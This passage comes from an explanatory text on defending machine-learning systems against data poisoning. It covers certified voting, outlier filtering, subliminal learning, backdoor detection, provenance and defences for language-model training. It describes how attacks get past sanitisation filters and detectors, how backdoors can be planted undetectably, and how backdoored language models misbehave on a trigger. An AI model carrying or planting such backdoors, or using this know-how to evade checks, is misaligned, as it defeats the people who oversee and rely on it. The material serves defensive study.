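The method works best on the digits. With 3,000 models, each one learns from about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the vote is right 93 per cent of the time and half the answers withstand 509 changes, or 0.85 per cent of the data. The small pictures are much harder to learn from so few examples. With 50 models, the vote is about 20 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network trained on all the data, and the median certificate covers only nine images. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the opponent planted 500 images to attack a network trained on the same collection. The vote might withstand that many, but a certificate for nine does not guarantee it.

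Levine and Feizi get much larger certificates by assuming that an opponent can change labels but not pictures. Each model can then train on all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89 per cent accuracy with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. This version might suit a company whose contractors label its own photographs, but it would not suit a mail provider, because spammers write messages as well as label them.

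A certificate shows only that a limited amount of poisoning did not change an answer, which may still be wrong. It covers the fewest poisoned records for inputs on which the models disagree most, and an opponent is likely to look among those inputs for a payment to disguise. However, each certificate assumes that the opponent uses the whole attack against one input, so changing many answers at once may require planting more records than any one certificate suggests.

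*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have fooled the models had they been trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each record to train several models, in a fixed pattern that still limits how many votes the record can affect.

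There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, both voting methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as they use the most data-efficient learner. In the earlier example of a rare kind of payment, if the bank has seen 200 such payments and a model needs 20 to learn from, the bank can train at most ten useful models. Even a unanimous vote among ten models withstands no more than five changes.

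### Filtering suspicious records

Operators more often try to remove poisoned records before training. A common method is to rank records by how unusual they are and discard the most unusual, perhaps 5 per cent of each class. This works well against crude attacks. In the bank's fraud file, the opponent planted ten payments with scores of 60 and moved the threshold from 5 to 7.3. If the bank discarded every payment scoring above 15, the opponent could do no better than plant ten payments with scores of 15. The threshold would then move only to about 5.2, and about one fraud in 44 would pass instead of nearly one in four.

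With many features, an opponent has more room to act within the filter's limits. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters, which remove records that

- lie far from the average of their class
- lie far from that average along the line between the two classes
- fit badly with a model trained on all the data
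- do not follow the main directions in which the data vary
- lie far from their nearest neighbours

The older attacks tested in the paper all failed against these filters, but its new attacks succeeded. They added poisoned records equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, which raised a linear classifier's error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam data and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB film reviews.

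Some filters are sensitive to a few records, which an opponent can exploit. The nearest-neighbour filter measured the distance from each record to its fifth-nearest neighbour, so a handful of records planted close together looked normal even when they were far from everything else. Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison in this way does not weaken an attack on a two-class support vector machine, because two distinct planted records, repeated as often as necessary, can do as much harm as a more varied set.

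Other filters, such as those based on distance from a class average, barely change when a few records are added. Against these, the opponent looks for the most harmful records within the filter's limits. One such attack starts with a bad classifier that still fits the training data fairly well, then finds records that would make training produce that classifier. Because the planted records fit the bad classifier, the operator cannot detect them by looking for records that the trained model gets wrong.

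Koh and colleagues also found that a larger penalty for complexity can make poisoning more damaging, even though it limits the influence of any one record. The classifier becomes less able to fit the poisoned records as a separate small group, so they can affect its other predictions more.

The opponent in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defence. Few real opponents know all of this. The results also cover only linear classifiers and automatic filters, whereas a person might notice that a planted email was a meaningless collection of words. Still, the experiments give a good reason not to trust a filter just because it stops attacks that were not designed to beat it. The SpamBayes defence had a similar weakness, since it missed the focused attack.

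### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters that inspect content assume that harmful records contain something harmful. Alex Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning shows that this assumption can fail. In their experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version of the experiment with cats.

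Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Other researchers found it in Google's Gemma 3.

A simplified calculation shows why the effect depends on a shared base model, the trained model from which teacher and student both start. Suppose the teacher differs from the base model by a small change δ in its parameters. Let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about Jδ. If the student starts from the same base and takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its parameters move by about ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

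δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher as a whole. If the student starts from different parameters, J is different and the argument no longer applies.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters fixed and training a small number of added ones. If this explanation is right, developers who fine-tune all the parameters should be less exposed to the effect. The explanation is harder to check for OpenAI's models because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

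To exploit subliminal learning, an outsider would need access to the target's base model and a way to get enough generated data into the target's training set. This is plausible when a company builds on a popular open model. The risk is greater inside a developer's own process, where one version of a model often writes training examples for the next. If someone has poisoned the first version, inspecting its examples for harmful content may not stop the next version from learning the harmful behaviour.

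### Finding and removing backdoors after training

Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot filter its training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides defences used after training into those that detect poisoned models, those that recognise inputs containing a trigger, and those that try to make the model behave normally. All three typically require access to the model's parameters and a small set of clean data.

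Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign every image to a particular class, and repeats this for each class. If a sticker-sized patch is enough for one class and the others need much larger changes, that class probably has a backdoor. STRIP, from the same year, blends an incoming image with several others. An ordinary image gets varying labels after blending, but an image with a trigger may keep getting the same label. Fine-pruning, from 2018, removes parts of a network that are inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor used those parts, and then trains the network a little more on clean data.

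Each method depends on an assumption about how backdoors work. Neural Cleanse looks for a small trigger, so it may miss a faint pattern spread across the whole image. Fine-pruning fails if the backdoor relies on the same parts of the network that process ordinary images.

Another method, spectral signatures, applies the idea behind robust averages to a network's internal representation of its training images. Within each class, it finds the direction in which the representations vary most, removes the images that are most extreme in that direction and retrains the network. The method works only if the operator still has the training data. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues designed attacks against defences of this type by adding the trigger to some images without changing their labels, which weakened the connection between the trigger and the false label. As a result, the network no longer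 represented the poisoned images as a clearly separate group, and defences that looked for such a group did badly.

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will find. For some kinds of model, examining the parameters does not reveal it either. The proof applies to an opponent who controls all of training, such as an untrustworthy contractor, and does not show that someone who only adds records could do the same. A clean test result therefore cannot replace trust in whoever trained the model.

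### Checking where records come from

Provenance checks examine who supplied a record and whether anyone has changed it since, so they can catch poison that looks harmless. For example, hashes can detect pictures swapped on expired domains. But a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the maintainer recorded, so hashes can't catch a picture that was already poisoned at that point.

A digital signature can similarly prove that a record came from a particular hospital or contractor, but not that the record is true. It mainly helps the operator trace a bad record to its source and remove everything else that source supplied. This would have helped the company whose partner's employees sabotaged its labels, once it had noticed the problem.

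Tracking provenance could prevent subliminal learning where content checks fail. A developer who records which model generated each training example can exclude examples from any untrusted model that shares the student's base model. This depends on accurate labelling, which she can expect from her own staff but not from strangers on the web.

Access control limits who can contribute and how much. A cap on each person's records makes an opponent open more accounts, which is easy if accounts are free and hard if each requires a passport. The operator can also build such a limit into Levine and Feizi's voting method. Their proof holds for records sorted by any fixed property, so the bank could sort payments by customer instead of by a hash of the whole record, sending all of one customer's payments to the same model. In the 39 to 12 vote, the bank could then be certain that no group of 13 customers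 had changed the result, even if each had made thousands of payments. However, the parts of the training data would be less equal in size, and the bank would have to stop anyone from falsifying the customer number.

The same idea works less well on web data. Sorting pages by website would limit an opponent who owns one site to influencing one model, but an opponent who posts comments on hundreds of other people's sites could still influence many models.

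### Defending the training of language models

Certified voting is hard to apply to pretraining. A developer would need at least 500 models to guarantee resistance to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted, because the number of poisoned documents a certificate covers cannot exceed half the number of models. Splitting their largest training set of 260 billion tokens among 500 models would leave each with 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest amount they used for any model. The models would also have to vote on each word of an answer, so every answer would take much more computation. Voting is more practical for small classifiers, such as those that screen documents before training.

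Developers therefore rely on defences without proofs, and experiments from the past two years suggest how an opponent would get around them. An opponent who expected a developer to rewrite web pages, as Graf and colleagues did, would plant false claims instead of gibberish, because a faithful rewrite preserves a page's meaning. One who expected clean training would choose a behaviour that the developer's examples do not contradict, like the backdoor that survived in Hu and colleagues' agents.

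Detection has made some progress. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the backdoored models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had built, and the classifiers predicted with high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that the signal might result from how Hubinger's team had planted the backdoors, so it might be weaker in a model that someone else had poisoned.

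In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for open language models that does not need to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments change the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger. This avoids trying every possible trigger, which would be impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token triggers alone. Microsoft said the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write varied but subtly insecure code would be harder to find.

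None of these results shows that a defence of language-model training withstands an opponent who has studied it. Rewriting and clean training each failed against some attacks that nobody had adapted to them, so neither offers a general guarantee. The detectors' success against known backdoors is useful evidence that they can catch careless opponents, but little evidence that they can catch careful ones. A stronger test would give a separate team the full details of a detector and enough computing power to train many poisoned models against it.
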